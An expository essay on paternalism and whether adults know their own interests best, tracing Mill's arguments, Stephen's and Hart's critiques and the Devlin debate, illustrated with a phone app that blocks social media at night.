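# Whether people know their own interests best: Mill's claim, Hart's critique, and systems that act on stated preferences

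## What it means to know one's own interests

Moral and political philosophers have long asked whether adults know their own interests better than other people do. The answer affects how far a state may restrict drugs or make people save for old age, when a doctor may override a patient, and what software should do with its users' instructions. In works of 1848 and 1859, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an adult is generally the better judge, and that others should not interfere in matters that concern nobody else. In 1963 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Mill had imagined someone with settled desires and clear self-knowledge, and that real people are often not like that. Their dispute combines several questions, which a small case helps to separate.

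Suppose someone asks an app at noon to block social media on their phone after eleven at night, then asks it at midnight to lift the block. The app cannot grant both requests, though the person means both. Nobody has tricked or threatened them, and the outcome affects nobody else.

### Wishes and interests

Both requests are stated preferences, meaning what a person says they want. A chosen preference, which economists call a revealed preference, is what the person's behaviour suggests they want. Here the behaviour conflicts too. If the user scrolled until two every night last month, that suggests a taste for scrolling, but the user also found a blocker and set it, which suggests a taste for being stopped. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are preferences revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests.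 They name five things that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Late-night scrolling involves the last of these, since the fun comes now and the tiredness tomorrow.

An informed preference is what a person would want with full information and clear reasoning. The noon user is rested and thinking ahead, but nothing in the case shows that the noon user's preference is the informed one. Suppose the user's sister went into labour at half past eleven and the family is posting news. The midnight user then knows something the noon user did not, and the noon user, if told, would have made an exception. If instead nothing has happened and the user is merely bored, the app may receive a request with exactly the same wording.

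A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better for them, whether or not they now want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that a donation to charity may be morally good while it remains an open question whether it is good for the donor. Similarly, whether the block is in the user's interests depends on how their own life goes with it and without it, not on whether scrolling is a vice or whether they owe an employer an alert morning.

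People can hold conflicting wishes without being confused. *Nudging to donate organs* describes a woman, Alice, who wants to donate her organs to save lives but also wants not to, because of a religious belief. Each wish is a partial ranking of her options, and her total ranking is whatever trade-off she herself would make between the two wishes. The paper treats this total ranking as what an outsider needs to know. Here and below, an outsider is anyone who might judge or act in a person's place, such as a state, a doctor, a relative, a company or an AI system. If the user of the blocker also has a total ranking, the app's designers may only need to discover it.

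The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives a reason to doubt this. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight normally makes sure that the hotel room has a television. Another traveller asks for a room without one because they expect to want the film. The first traveller plans like a manager, anticipating later wishes and trying to satisfy them. Schelling thinks the second has no such manager and behaves as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what the other does in its turn. He claims only that people behave as if this were so. But if even that is right, there may be no total ranking to discover, at noon or at midnight, and whoever answers the user's second request has to take a side.

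Most bystanders would side with the noon preference. Schelling is inclined to do the same, but he distrusts the inclination. A person who refuses to get out of bed cannot properly picture being late for work, so we discount that person's preference. Schelling asks whether the person who set the alarm could properly picture getting up. He answers yes, but points out that he writes only when awake, so the self that would rather sleep goes unrepresented. Observers also have a stake, since they benefit when other people get their work done. Both warnings apply to the blocker, which people mostly design and discuss in the daytime.

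### Is the refusal paternalistic?

Suppose the app keeps the block in place. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin tied the word to coercion, defining it as interference with someone's liberty of action that is justified only by reasons referring to that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Paternalism*, loosens this into three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented to it, and if whoever is responsible for it acts only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

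The midnight refusal easily meets the interference condition, though a user with a laptop on the desk loses little. The belief condition is harder to apply because a simple blocker follows a rule and has no beliefs, so the relevant beliefs are those of its designers. The condition is met if they made the block hard to lift because they thought customers could not be trusted with their own evenings, but not if they did so because customers were paying for exactly that.

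The case depends mainly on consent, which the user gave at noon and withdrew at midnight. Grill (2012), in the encyclopedia article *Paternalism*, compares two precedents. Volunteers in medical research may withdraw at any time, whatever they signed. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them in advance to ignore whatever he ordered later. Philosophers either do not count the sailors' refusal to untie him as paternalism or count it as a special case, "self-paternalism". Grill leaves open when, and for how long, others may help a person restrain a future self. The blocker's user resembles Odysseus only if the noon request included an instruction to ignore the midnight one. Perhaps it did so implicitly, since a block that users can lift on request does little to restrain them. But some people want only a moment's delay to reconsider,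 and for them a firm refusal goes beyond what they agreed to.

By contrast, a phone maker meets all three conditions if it switches on the same block for every customer, unasked, because it thinks they will sleep better. This would be soft paternalism if the company interfered only with choices that were not informed or voluntary enough, and hard paternalism if it also interfered with choices that were.

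### What there is to be mistaken about

Dworkin's encyclopedia entry describes two people who try to jump out of a window, one because he believes he will float gently to the ground and the other because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The first is wrong about a fact, and so about the means to his ends. The second may understand how falling works; if he is mistaken, it is about what is worth having. Whether that counts as a mistake about his own interests depends on what interests are, and philosophers disagree about this. The standard division, which dates to Derek Parfit's 1984 work, has three kinds of theory.

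According to hedonism, a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, most mistakes about one's interests are bad forecasts of feeling. The midnight user may expect an hour of scrolling to be more enjoyable than it turns out to be, or the next morning to be less miserable. They know how they feel now, but the decision depends on how they will feel later. Hedonism also leaves room for error about ends. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their noticing that none of it was real. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake. A consistent hedonist has to reply that someone who refuses, and has less pleasure as a result, has made the mistake.

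Desire theories identify well-being with getting what one wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) sets out the simplest version, on which a person benefits whenever something they want to be so is so. Heathwood tests this on a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Getting the pie, Heathwood answers, is good for him in itself but bad for him all things considered, because the reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. The man is wrong about consequences, but on this theory he can hardly be wrong about ends, because his wanting a thing for its own sake is what makes it good for him. At most he can misread what he wants. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well-being?* (Heathwood, 2019) separates wanting something in the thin sense of being disposed to go after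 it from being genuinely attracted to it. If only attraction counts, a user who keeps swiping at posts that hold no appeal gets little from having the block lifted, and may not notice.

That still leaves two desires to weigh. Adding up satisfied desires gives odd results, as Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. The drug is free and always available but gives no pleasure. Every morning it produces a very strong desire for more, and the addict suffers if that desire goes unmet. An addict satisfies many desires, yet it is hard to see why anyone should start taking the drug. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. On that version, the noon request has an advantage only if it belongs to a wish about how to live, rather than being a passing resolution after a bad night.

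Other desire theorists count only informed desires, so on their view people can be mistaken about their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes an orphan raised in a monastery who can stay a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside. He gets what he wants, but he might have wanted something else had he known what life outside was like. Philosophers have long disputed how to correct people's desires in this way.

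Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not merely because the person enjoys or wants them. These theories leave the most room for people to be wrong about their own interests. Suppose a brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed and free of neurosis, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. That life may well be the best one for her according to the informed-desire theory. An objective list theorist can say that she is mistaken about her own good, even though she has no facts wrong. The theorist could say the same of a contented midnight scroller if the scrolling crowds out friends and learning, but the verdict may be different if the scrolling consists of talking to friends. A list can also include autonomy, which means living by one's own judgment. In that case, the refusal takes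 away something good for the user even on nights when the sleep benefits them.

Which theory of interests we accept affects who is likely to judge a person's interests well. If interests depend on a person's own desires, an outsider has to learn those desires first, usually from the person. But an outsider may know as well as anyone that friendship is good for someone, if it is good for people in general. Mill's view is therefore easiest to defend on the simplest desire theory, though that theory makes his claim about ends nearly true by definition.

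### Four claims in one

The claim that people know their own interests best can mean several things. Mill's argument, as Dworkin reconstructs it, goes from premises about what people know and care about to a rule against interference.

1. People know their own circumstances and feelings.
2. They care more than anyone else about how their own lives go.
3. They therefore generally judge their own interests better than any outsider would.
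4. They therefore have the right to decide.

The best-judge claim is that people judge their own interests better than outsiders do. The statements about knowledge and concern support it, but neither is enough to establish it. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), Robert Goodin argues that a person's interests are not the same as their mental states, even if nobody else can get inside their head. Saying "It is in my interest" offers other people a reason, whereas "I want it" is only a demand. If others can understand the reason, they can also assess it, sometimes before the person has spoken. The user knows better than anyone how tired they feel, but a doctor may know better what a month of short nights will do to them. Caring about an outcome gives a person a motive to think carefully, which helps somewhat, but plenty of people care intensely about their health and choose useless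 remedies.

Testing the best-judge claim requires comparing how often people choose well for themselves with how often an outsider would choose well for them, and critics often measure only the first. Suppose the user, left alone, makes the better choice on 60 per cent of nights, and an outsider deciding for them would do so on 50 per cent. The user is wrong 40 per cent of the time but is still the better judge. Now suppose the user is right on 90 per cent of nights and the outsider on 95 per cent. The user judges very well, but the best-judge claim is false for that decision. Evidence of people's mistakes, however extensive, therefore cannot refute the claim without evidence of how well an outsider would choose, including the mistakes the outsider would make through ignorance, haste or self-interest.

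Goodin accepts that the claim that people know their own interests best is empirical, and concludes that it is usually but not always true. He thinks people judge badly when they have adapted their preferences to what they can bring themselves to do, when the decision depends on probabilities, and when the consequences lie far in the future. He expects public officials might do better in such cases. The psychology he cites is mainly about where people judge badly. Whether actual officials do better is a separate question, and the answer could easily differ between decisions about pensions and decisions about bedtimes.

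The blocker example shows another limit of the best-judge claim. The claim is that a person judges their own interests better than outsiders do, but the conflicting requests at noon and midnight come from the same person. Someone could fully accept the claim and still not know which request to follow.

One could defend letting people decide for themselves solely on the ground that they choose better, but the right to decide does not depend on that claim. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) distinguishes this practical kind of argument, on which permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, from an appeal to a right of autonomy, which paternalism violates whatever its results. Dworkin finds both arguments in Mill, who also valued being able to choose whether or not the choice is wise. Someone who appeals to autonomy can admit that a doctor or a well-built app would choose better,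 yet deny that this gives either of them any authority. Theories of well-being do not settle the matter, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a person can consistently hold a highly élitist account of the good life and oppose all paternalistic interference.

Goodin criticises two other arguments for the right, neither of which claims that people judge well. The first is that only the person choosing will suffer if the choice goes wrong. Goodin objects that this is often untrue. For example, a driver who misjudges a gap while overtaking also injures the people in the oncoming car. The second is that people ought to answer for their own lives. Goodin says this might justify letting them decide, but not making them decide when they would rather hand the decision over. The noon request is a small example of handing a decision over.

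A right to decide may well include a right to bind oneself, in which case the same right supports both the earlier request to be bound and the later request to be released. American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, mostly resolved such conflicts in favour of the later request. A guest at a weight-loss resort could not give the managers legal power to hold them there until they had lost the weight. The guest could agree to pay no fee unless the managers succeeded in keeping them there, but the managers had to let the guest leave on request.

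## Mill's argument that people judge their own interests best, 1848 to 1859

Mill used the claim that people judge their own interests best in two books, for different purposes. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he asked which tasks governments should take on. He endorsed the popular saying that people understand their own interests better than the government does and care for them more. He thought this was true of most of the business of life, but listed some large exceptions. In *On Liberty* (1859), he used similar grounds to defend a much stricter rule, that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. It may warn him, argue with him or plead with him for his own good, but may not force him.

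Mill gives up any appeal to abstract right. He says he will defend his rule against helping people by force on the grounds that it is useful, in a broad sense that includes people's lasting interest in improving themselves. He therefore has to justify the rule even though it seems wasteful whenever force would help.

### The argument from knowledge and concern

Chapter IV of *On Liberty* packs the main argument into one paragraph. Taken apart, it runs roughly as follows:

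1. People care more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps someone strongly attached to them.
2. They have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else has.
3. When society overrules a person in what concerns only that person, it has to rely on general presumptions about what is good for people.
4. Those presumptions may be false, and society is as likely as not to misapply even the true ones to individual cases.
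5. Letting others constrain people for their own good therefore does far more harm than the mistakes people make after hearing advice and warnings.

In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill relies heavily on the premise that people care more about their own interests than others do. He says a government can gather information more easily than a private trader and can pay for the best talent, yet it usually does worse because it has less at stake in the result. Mill makes an exception to the premise for close attachment. For example, a wife or an old friend may care about a man's health more than he does. *On Liberty* still forbids them to coerce him, so in their case the rule against coercion must rest on something other than a difference in concern.

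Mill claims only that people have better *means* of knowing their own feelings and circumstances. Having the means to know something is not the same as knowing it, and feelings and circumstances are not the same as interests. To get from one to the other, Mill needs people to differ enough that what is good for someone depends on facts about that person in particular. He argues in chapter III that they do. He says a man cannot get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill thinks it is harder still to fit him with a life.

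An outsider who lacks these particulars has to fall back on presumptions, such as that drink ruins people or that marriage steadies them. Mill guesses that people misapply even true presumptions about half the time, but he offers no evidence for the figure. He says his strongest argument is that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly. On questions of duty to others, a majority only has to judge how a practice would affect its own members, so the claim that people judge their own interests best supports trusting its judgment. On private conduct, it is at best judging what is good for other people, and often it considers only its own tastes. Mill imagines a country whose Muslim majority bans pork for everyone. Their disgust is sincere, but he denies that it gives them a right to control what other people eat.

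The examples support Mill on intolerance. They show less about an outsider who honestly wants to help and knows something relevant, such as a doctor. Mill considers a similar objection, that some ways of living have always failed and society should stop each generation from falling over the same precipice. He replies that a public that forbids only what universal experience condemns is easy to imagine, but nobody has ever seen one. He adds that society already has every citizen's childhood in which to teach prudence. The first reply concerns how a public will use a power once it has it, and would hold even if the public were right about which ways of living fail.

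### Counting right answers

To illustrate the argument, suppose 100 people each need either A or B, and A is better for 70 of them and B for the other 30. A law that gives everybody A is right for 70. If people choose for themselves, the number who get the better option depends on how often they choose correctly. The table is based on the assumption that people in both groups are equally accurate.

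| Who decides | Right for the 70 | Right for the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law imposing A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| People who choose correctly 80% of the time | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| People who choose correctly 60% of the time | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| An outsider who knows each case and is right 85% of the time | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85 |

Free choice does better than the law in the second row and worse in the third. The two are equal when people choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, because A suits 70 per cent of them. If A suited only 50 per cent, free choice would do better once people were right more than 50 per cent of the time. If A suited 95 per cent, they would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Mill's argument therefore relies heavily on differences between people, so it is strong for careers and marriages, where their needs vary widely, and weak for drinking water, where they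 vary little.

Mill also notes that the law can fail by starting from a false presumption. Legislators who wrongly believe that B suits most people will impose B and be right for 30 per cent of them. If people choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, legislators need at least a 75 per cent chance of picking A to do as well on average. The law should also be compared with people who have had advice, since Mill allows others to give as much advice as they like. If a pamphlet raises people's accuracy from 60 to 75 per cent, the law loses its advantage.

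The last row is a problem for Mill, because an outsider who knows individual cases and is right 85 per cent of the time beats both the law and the better choosers. Mill answers that society has no such outsider, because those who interfere know no more about a person's circumstances than any onlooker. If they are right half the time, as he guesses, they get 50 cases right and do worse than even the poor choosers. The argument does not show whether the true figure is nearer 50 or 85 per cent, and it presumably varies with the decision and the outsider.

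Counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the wrong option does ten units of harm to each of the 30 people and one unit to each of the 70. The law's mistakes then do 300 units of harm. People who are right 60 per cent of the time make 28 mistakes in the larger group and 12 in the smaller, which do 148 units of harm, so free choice does better despite being right less often. If the harms are reversed, the law's mistakes do 30 units of harm, while the mistakes of even those people who are right 80 per cent of the time do 146.

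The count also covers only one round of choices. If the same choice comes up every year and people can see how the last one turned out, the 60 per cent may rise to 80. People get no such practice when the law always chooses for them, though practice teaches little when results take decades to appear. Finally, the 85 per cent figure measures only the outsider's ability. An outsider who earns money whenever somebody takes A may recommend A to everyone. Mill discusses keepers of gambling houses, who make their living by encouraging what the state believes to be harmful. He finds considerable force in the case for restricting them while leaving gamblers free, but does not settle the question.

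### Choosing as exercise

In Chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill defends individual choice with an argument that does not depend on people choosing well. He says people exercise perception, judgment and self-control only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets the world pick their plan of life needs only an ape's power of imitation. Mill grants that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what they would be worth as a human being compared with others. He adds that even if automatons in human form could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss.

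Part of Mill's argument is about consequences, since people who practise choosing become better at it. But he also says that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of laying out their life is best because it is their own, whether or not it is best in itself. In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill applies the point about practice to whole nations. Even if a government could recruit all the ablest people in the country, he thinks citizens should still run much of their own business, because running it is a large part of their practical education.

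This argument can support free choice even against the outsider who is right 85 per cent of the time, but it is weaker for choices that end a person's capacity to choose. *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill on The Victorian Web, considers someone who takes a risk that may kill or disable them. Stopping them might preserve more self-development than it prevents. It finds in Mill the reply that only the person taking the risk can judge whether the motive is worth it. That reply relies on the argument about knowledge, so the two arguments are less independent here than they first appear. The strength of the development argument also depends on how much others decide for a person. A lifetime of such decisions may well stunt someone, but a ban on one dangerous product probably does not.

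### Where the economics book makes exceptions

In Book V, chapter XI of the *Principles*, Mill says that a workman generally knows the best means of making a thing, then asks whether the customer knows if it is worth having. He thinks the customer usually does know this about material goods, because they satisfy a want or a taste, and the person who feels it is the final judge of it. He makes an exception for goods that improve people's character, because "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation." He argues that those who most need education usually want it least and would not know how to find it if they did want it, so the market supplies the wrong thing or nothing.

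Here Mill concedes that an outsider can judge a person's ends better than the person does, a larger concession than saying the outsider knows more about means. Goodin describes utilitarianism as essentially a morality that respects preferences and refuses to recognise any good that nobody thinks good. Mill's exception fits that description only if the preferences that count include the ones people would form after being educated. The exception also invites the suspicion Mill taught readers to have of majorities, because he says a tolerably civilised government may assume, without presumption, that it is more cultivated than the average citizen, and governments assume this easily.

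Mill's remedy limits the danger because the state may set up schools and colleges but must not compel or bribe anyone to attend them, or claim a monopoly. It may require parents to have their children taught the basics, for the sake of the child and of society. As The Victorian Web points out, none of this coerces a normal adult for that adult's own good. State schools and colleges let people try education, whose value they could not judge beforehand.

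Mill next makes an exception for people who cannot judge their own interests, such as young children and the insane. He notes that when parents manage a child's affairs, the child is not the one judging its interests, and that parents often abuse this power. He then objects to the Factory Acts, which restricted women's working hours along with children's. He says women are as capable as men of managing their own concerns, but are hindered by a law that gives a wife's earnings to her husband and compels her to live with him. Someone who seems incapable of choosing may only lack the power to act on a choice, and a reformer who mistakes that lack of power for incapacity will restrict the wrong person.

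Mill was less careful about other peoples. *On Liberty* excludes what it calls "backward states of society" from its principle and accepts despotism over them if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. Mill had worked since 1823 in the London offices of the East India Company, which governed much of India. He distrusted outsiders because they look on from a distance and mistake their own tastes for other people's good. These reasons apply at least as well to colonial rulers as to English majorities. Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, quotes an 1865 letter in which Mill says that one country has no chance of properly understanding another's internal affairs, though the letter limits this point to civilised countries.

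### Why present experience counts

Another exception in the *Principles* covers people who decide irrevocably now what will be best for them at some distant time. Mill says the presumption in favour of a person's judgment holds only where that judgment rests on actual experience, and especially on present experience. His main example is marriage, which couples could then hardly ever leave. He wants the law to be very wary of permanent engagements. It should refuse to enforce some, make sure people enter the others only after careful thought, and let an impartial authority release those who can show good cause.

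Mill treats people's conduct as evidence of what suits them. Someone who could leave a job but stays gives fresh evidence each day that it suits them. A person who signed up for life at eighteen gave that evidence only once, before knowing what the work was like, and staying proves nothing if they cannot leave. Mill therefore trusts people's foresight less than the phrase "best judge" suggests. He relies instead on their being able to try something, notice how it goes and change course. A user who sets a phone blocker at noon falls mostly outside Mill's exception, because they have had plenty of late nights to learn from and the block ends in the morning.

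Present experience can mislead too. A smoker's lungs may show no sign of damage for thirty years. People may also persist in a habit only because it is hard to stop, and The Victorian Web includes addiction among the things that can impair a later choice even when the first was free. So conduct is most reliable as evidence of people's interests when its effects come quickly and stopping is easy.

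### The bridge, the poison and the slave

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Mill says this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because being free means doing what one wants, and the man has no wish to end up in the water. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill would only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the condition of the bridge, which the passer-by knows, and on the man's reasons for crossing, which only he knows. Today this position would be called soft paternalism. Holding the man back substitutes for warning him, so it is no longer justified once he understands the danger. However, someone determined to interfere could interpret "absorbed" very broadly.

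Labels on poison work in the same way when there is more time. The state may require them because a buyer cannot want to be unaware that the product is poisonous. Mill rejects a general requirement for a doctor's certificate, which would always cost money and would sometimes make the drug unavailable for legitimate uses. He allows a rule that sellers record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, as a precaution against murder rather than for the buyer's benefit. He likewise argues that a tax meant purely to make alcohol harder to get differs only in degree from a ban, but that a state that has to raise revenue anyway may reasonably choose to tax alcohol.

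Mill's position on slavery contracts is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He approves of the law's refusal to enforce an agreement by which a person sells himself into slavery, for two reasons. First, the reason for letting people dispose of their own lives is respect for their liberty, which this sale would permanently end. Second, a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chose is at least endurable to him, but a slave who cannot leave provides no further evidence of this. The second reason applies the *Principles* argument about irrevocable commitments to its most extreme case.

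The Victorian Web finds Mill's appeal to liberty unclear. People give up some freedom in every contract, often for money, and Mill does not object. Although he thought Mormon polygamy violated women's liberty, he even opposed intervention against it because the women had entered the marriages voluntarily. The site suggests defending him instead on the ground that, by the time a master asks a court to enforce the contract, the slave no longer consents, so the court would be helping one person to harm another. This explains well why the law should not enforce the sale, but it gives no reason to stop someone from serving a master for life if they keep wanting to, and it would permit a limited contract that came up for renewal often. Gerald Dworkin later used the same passage to defend some paternalism.

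### A presumption in one book, a prohibition in the other

The two books differ partly because they cover different things. The chapter in the *Principles* deals with manufactures, schools, companies and contracts. The rule in *On Liberty* protects conduct that affects only the person concerned, and Mill says there that free trade rests on separate but equally solid grounds. In the *Principles*, Mill also draws a circle around each adult that no government should overstep, and it includes whatever does not affect the interests of others. Most of the exceptions in the *Principles* would leave the rule in *On Liberty* intact, because a state can build a college or decline to enforce a lifelong contract without compelling any competent adult to do anything.

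In *Between Autonomy and State Regulation*, Cohen-Almagor argues that Mill's examples allow far more government interference than his general statements suggest, including hard paternalism about marriage, having children and divorce. Mill's texts do not support this reading in every case. He defends laws against marrying without the means to support a family by arguing that the children would suffer and that, in an overpopulated country, more births would lower other workers' wages. These are harms to others, so this defence is not paternalistic. On divorce, he says that obligations to a spouse and children should make little difference to the legal freedom to separate. Cohen-Almagor is more convincing when he doubts that much conduct affects nobody else. If he is right, Mill's rule protects very little, however strict it is.

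In the *Principles*, Mill says only that *most* people judge their own interests better than a law or an official could. Why, then, would someone who judges rules by their results adopt a rule of never interfering?

Turner answers by separating the two arguments. The argument from development supports only a presumption against interference, which a large enough benefit could override. The absolute rule comes from the argument from competence. On Turner's reading, Mill gives each decision to whoever is most likely to make it well, and thinks that a rational adult is always that person when only their own good is at stake. Before the result is known, it would therefore be irrational to let anyone else decide. Mill argued similarly that local authorities should control purely local business, and his proposal to give educated people extra votes also rested on competence. Turner concedes that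 "always" is contentious, and thinks Mill could drop it in light of modern psychology without weakening the argument from development.

Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, replies that Mill knew competent adults act foolishly, listed their faults at length, and still denied others the right to overrule them. Riley treats the right to choose for oneself as a permission to make choices that are not the best available, and others have a duty not to interfere with it. The right therefore does not depend on the person always being the best judge. Riley grounds the duty in Mill's theory that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. On Riley's reading, the security people get from having such rights is a pleasure of a higher kind than any that conflicts with it, so no amount of those other pleasures could outweigh it.

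Mill's remarks about fools do not refute Turner, because a fool may still judge his own case better than his neighbours would. The passage on education is better evidence for Riley, because Mill says there that a government may know better than most people what they need. But Riley's solution makes the ban depend on a theory of pleasure that few people hold and that Mill, by Riley's account, admitted was partly a hypothesis. Elsewhere Riley attributes to Mill a more modest claim, that a competent person with the available public information is the best judge of her own good *as she conceives it*. This claim fits the bridge example exactly, and it is easier to defend than the best-judge claim because it leaves open whether she conceives her good correctly.

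Chapter IV suggests a simpler reason for having no exceptions. Even if outsiders sometimes judge better, someone has to decide when, and Mill expects that power to go to a majority that confuses its tastes with other people's welfare. A strict rule might then do more good than a flexible one, although it would sometimes protect a bad choice. This argument is still about results, and it doesn't require every adult to always be the best judge of their own interests. But it does depend on Mill being right to distrust the people who would administer the exceptions.

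## Hart's critique and the debate that produced it, 1873 to 1963

James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill's rule against compelling adults for their own good within fourteen years of its publication. Stephen was a barrister and journalist who had recently served as the legal member of the Viceroy's Council in India. His *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* appeared in the *Pall Mall Gazette* in the winter of 1872 to 1873 and as a book that March. Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) describes him as an untechnical utilitarian who distrusted abstract principles and weighed the advantages and disadvantages of each policy. He agreed with Mill that rules should be judged by their results, but he thought Mill's rule failed that test.

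Stephen objects that Mill never proved his crucial premise. To rule out all compulsion of adults for their own good, Mill would have to show that they know their interests so well, and are so disposed to pursue them, that compulsion could never promote those interests. Stephen is right to include pursuit as well as knowledge, because a man may know that gin is ruining him and keep drinking it.

Stephen also challenged the exceptions to Mill's rule. Mill allowed others to coerce children, and he allowed rulers such as the Mughal emperor Akbar to coerce whole peoples whom Mill considered backward. Stephen replied that maturity is a matter of degree, and that one person may be more mature at fifteen than another at thirty. He asked why educated Englishmen could not coerce an ignorant shopkeeper for his own good if Akbar could coerce Hindu nobles for theirs. The inconsistency is real, but Mill's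 defenders can also remove it by giving the nobles the protection that Mill gave the shopkeeper.

Stephen asked Mill to prove more than he needed to. Suppose force would benefit one adult in fifty, but officials cannot tell which one. The proposition that Stephen wanted proved is then false, yet a ban on force may still give the best results. Stephen would answer that officials sometimes can tell, so they should judge particular cases instead of following a general ban, which is a fair answer if they judge those cases well.

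Stephen's own book gives reasons for doubt on that point. He wanted law and public opinion to respect privacy scrupulously, and he compared regulating family life or friendship to pulling an eyelash out of a man's eye with tongs. He also thought men superior to women in intellect and character, and argued that legal inequality in marriage benefited women. Many women would have disputed this, and Mill had written a book disputing it on their behalf. Law & Liberty's *A Victorian Case for Ordered Liberty* quotes Stephen's complaint that Mill had "formed too favourable an estimate of human nature." But a low estimate of human nature applies to rulers too. Liberty Fund's account shows that Stephen expected democracy to give power to political managers who only had to satisfy an ignorant multitude, and these managers would have had to decide when to compel their neighbours.

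### Why consent is no defence to assault

H. L. A. Hart took up the question ninety years later, during a debate about sex and the criminal law. In 1957 a British government committee chaired by Lord Wolfenden had recommended that Parliament decriminalize private, consensual sex between men. The committee held that the criminal law should preserve public order and decency, protect people from offence and injury, and guard against exploitation, and that a realm of private morality must remain "not the law's business."

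The judge Patrick Devlin attacked this reasoning in a lecture to the British Academy in 1959. According to *Taking Law Seriously* (Cane, 2006), Devlin held that the criminal law exists to protect society as well as individuals, and that a society includes the shared moral and political ideas without which people could not live together. Hart replied in a radio broadcast, then in three lectures at Stanford University in 1962, published the next year as *Law, Liberty and Morality*. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) describes the book's subject as the relations between legal moralism (using the law to enforce morality even where nobody is harmed), moral principles and social morality, with sexual morality as the special topic. Hart discusses whether people know their own interests in only a few pages, in answer to one of Devlin's examples.

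Devlin's example is the rule that a victim's consent does not excuse a killing or a deliberate assault. Someone who kills a friend at the friend's request has committed murder. Devlin reasoned that a law meant to protect individuals would let them decline its protection. Since this law does not, he thought the only explanation was that society requires everyone to observe certain moral principles, such as the sanctity of life. He concluded that anyone who wants to keep the rule has accepted that the law may enforce morality, and so has no principled objection to its doing so in private sexual conduct.

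Hart answered that the rule may instead protect people against themselves. He found it strange to have to insist on this in the mid-twentieth century, when British law was full of paternalism. It was a crime, for example, to supply narcotics to adults without a prescription. Parliament might have meant to punish sellers for their wickedness, but it might equally have meant to protect buyers. Hart pointed out that Mill had listed these motives separately. Mill held that a man should not be compelled for his own good or happiness, or because others thought it right.

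Hart made the same point about laws against cruelty to animals. People often assumed that these laws could only be meant to punish immorality, since they protect no human being. Hart replied that they may be meant to prevent the animals' suffering. Someone who supports them for that reason need not support punishing immorality that causes no suffering.

This refutes the claim that only one explanation exists, but it does not establish which explanation is historically correct or whether the rule is a good one. The exceptions in English law fit Hart's account fairly well. For example, a patient can consent to surgery, which wounds the patient but usually does them good. Boxing is harder to explain on either account. In any case, Devlin's charge of inconsistency fails, because a person can support the rule about assault out of concern for victims and still oppose punishing men for sex that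 harms neither of them.

### What Devlin thought the law could enforce

Hart then turned to Devlin's positive case and distinguished two theses. The moderate thesis is that a shared morality holds society together, so society may punish immorality for the same reason it punishes treason. The extreme thesis is that enforcing morality is valuable even if immorality does not weaken society. Hart attributed the moderate thesis to Devlin and the extreme one to Stephen.

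The moderate thesis depends on the factual claim that private departures from accepted sexual morality threaten a society's existence, and Hart said that Devlin offered almost no evidence for it. He wrote that no reputable historian had found this to be true, and he gave the claim no more weight than the emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspected that Devlin had moved from the truth that every society needs some shared morality to the idea that a society is identical with its current morality. If that were so, no society could change its morality, because each change would replace it with a different society.

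Cane thinks later readers have been unfair to Devlin. Devlin appealed to the views of reasonable or right-minded people, and did not believe that most people's disapproval was enough to make conduct criminal. He told legislators to tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows and to respect privacy. On Cane's reading, he was asking what democratic lawmakers should do when citizens disagree deeply and no argument will settle the matter. That is a better question than Hart gave him credit for. But Devlin wanted concern for freedom and privacy to guide legislators without binding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his view that it is "not possible to set theoretical limits" to the state's power to legislate against immorality.

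Neither thesis requires anyone to know what is good for the person who faces punishment. A legislator who follows Devlin considers the effects on society. Paternalist legislators need a reason to think the person has judged badly, because they consider the effects on that person, and Hart went on to look for such a reason.

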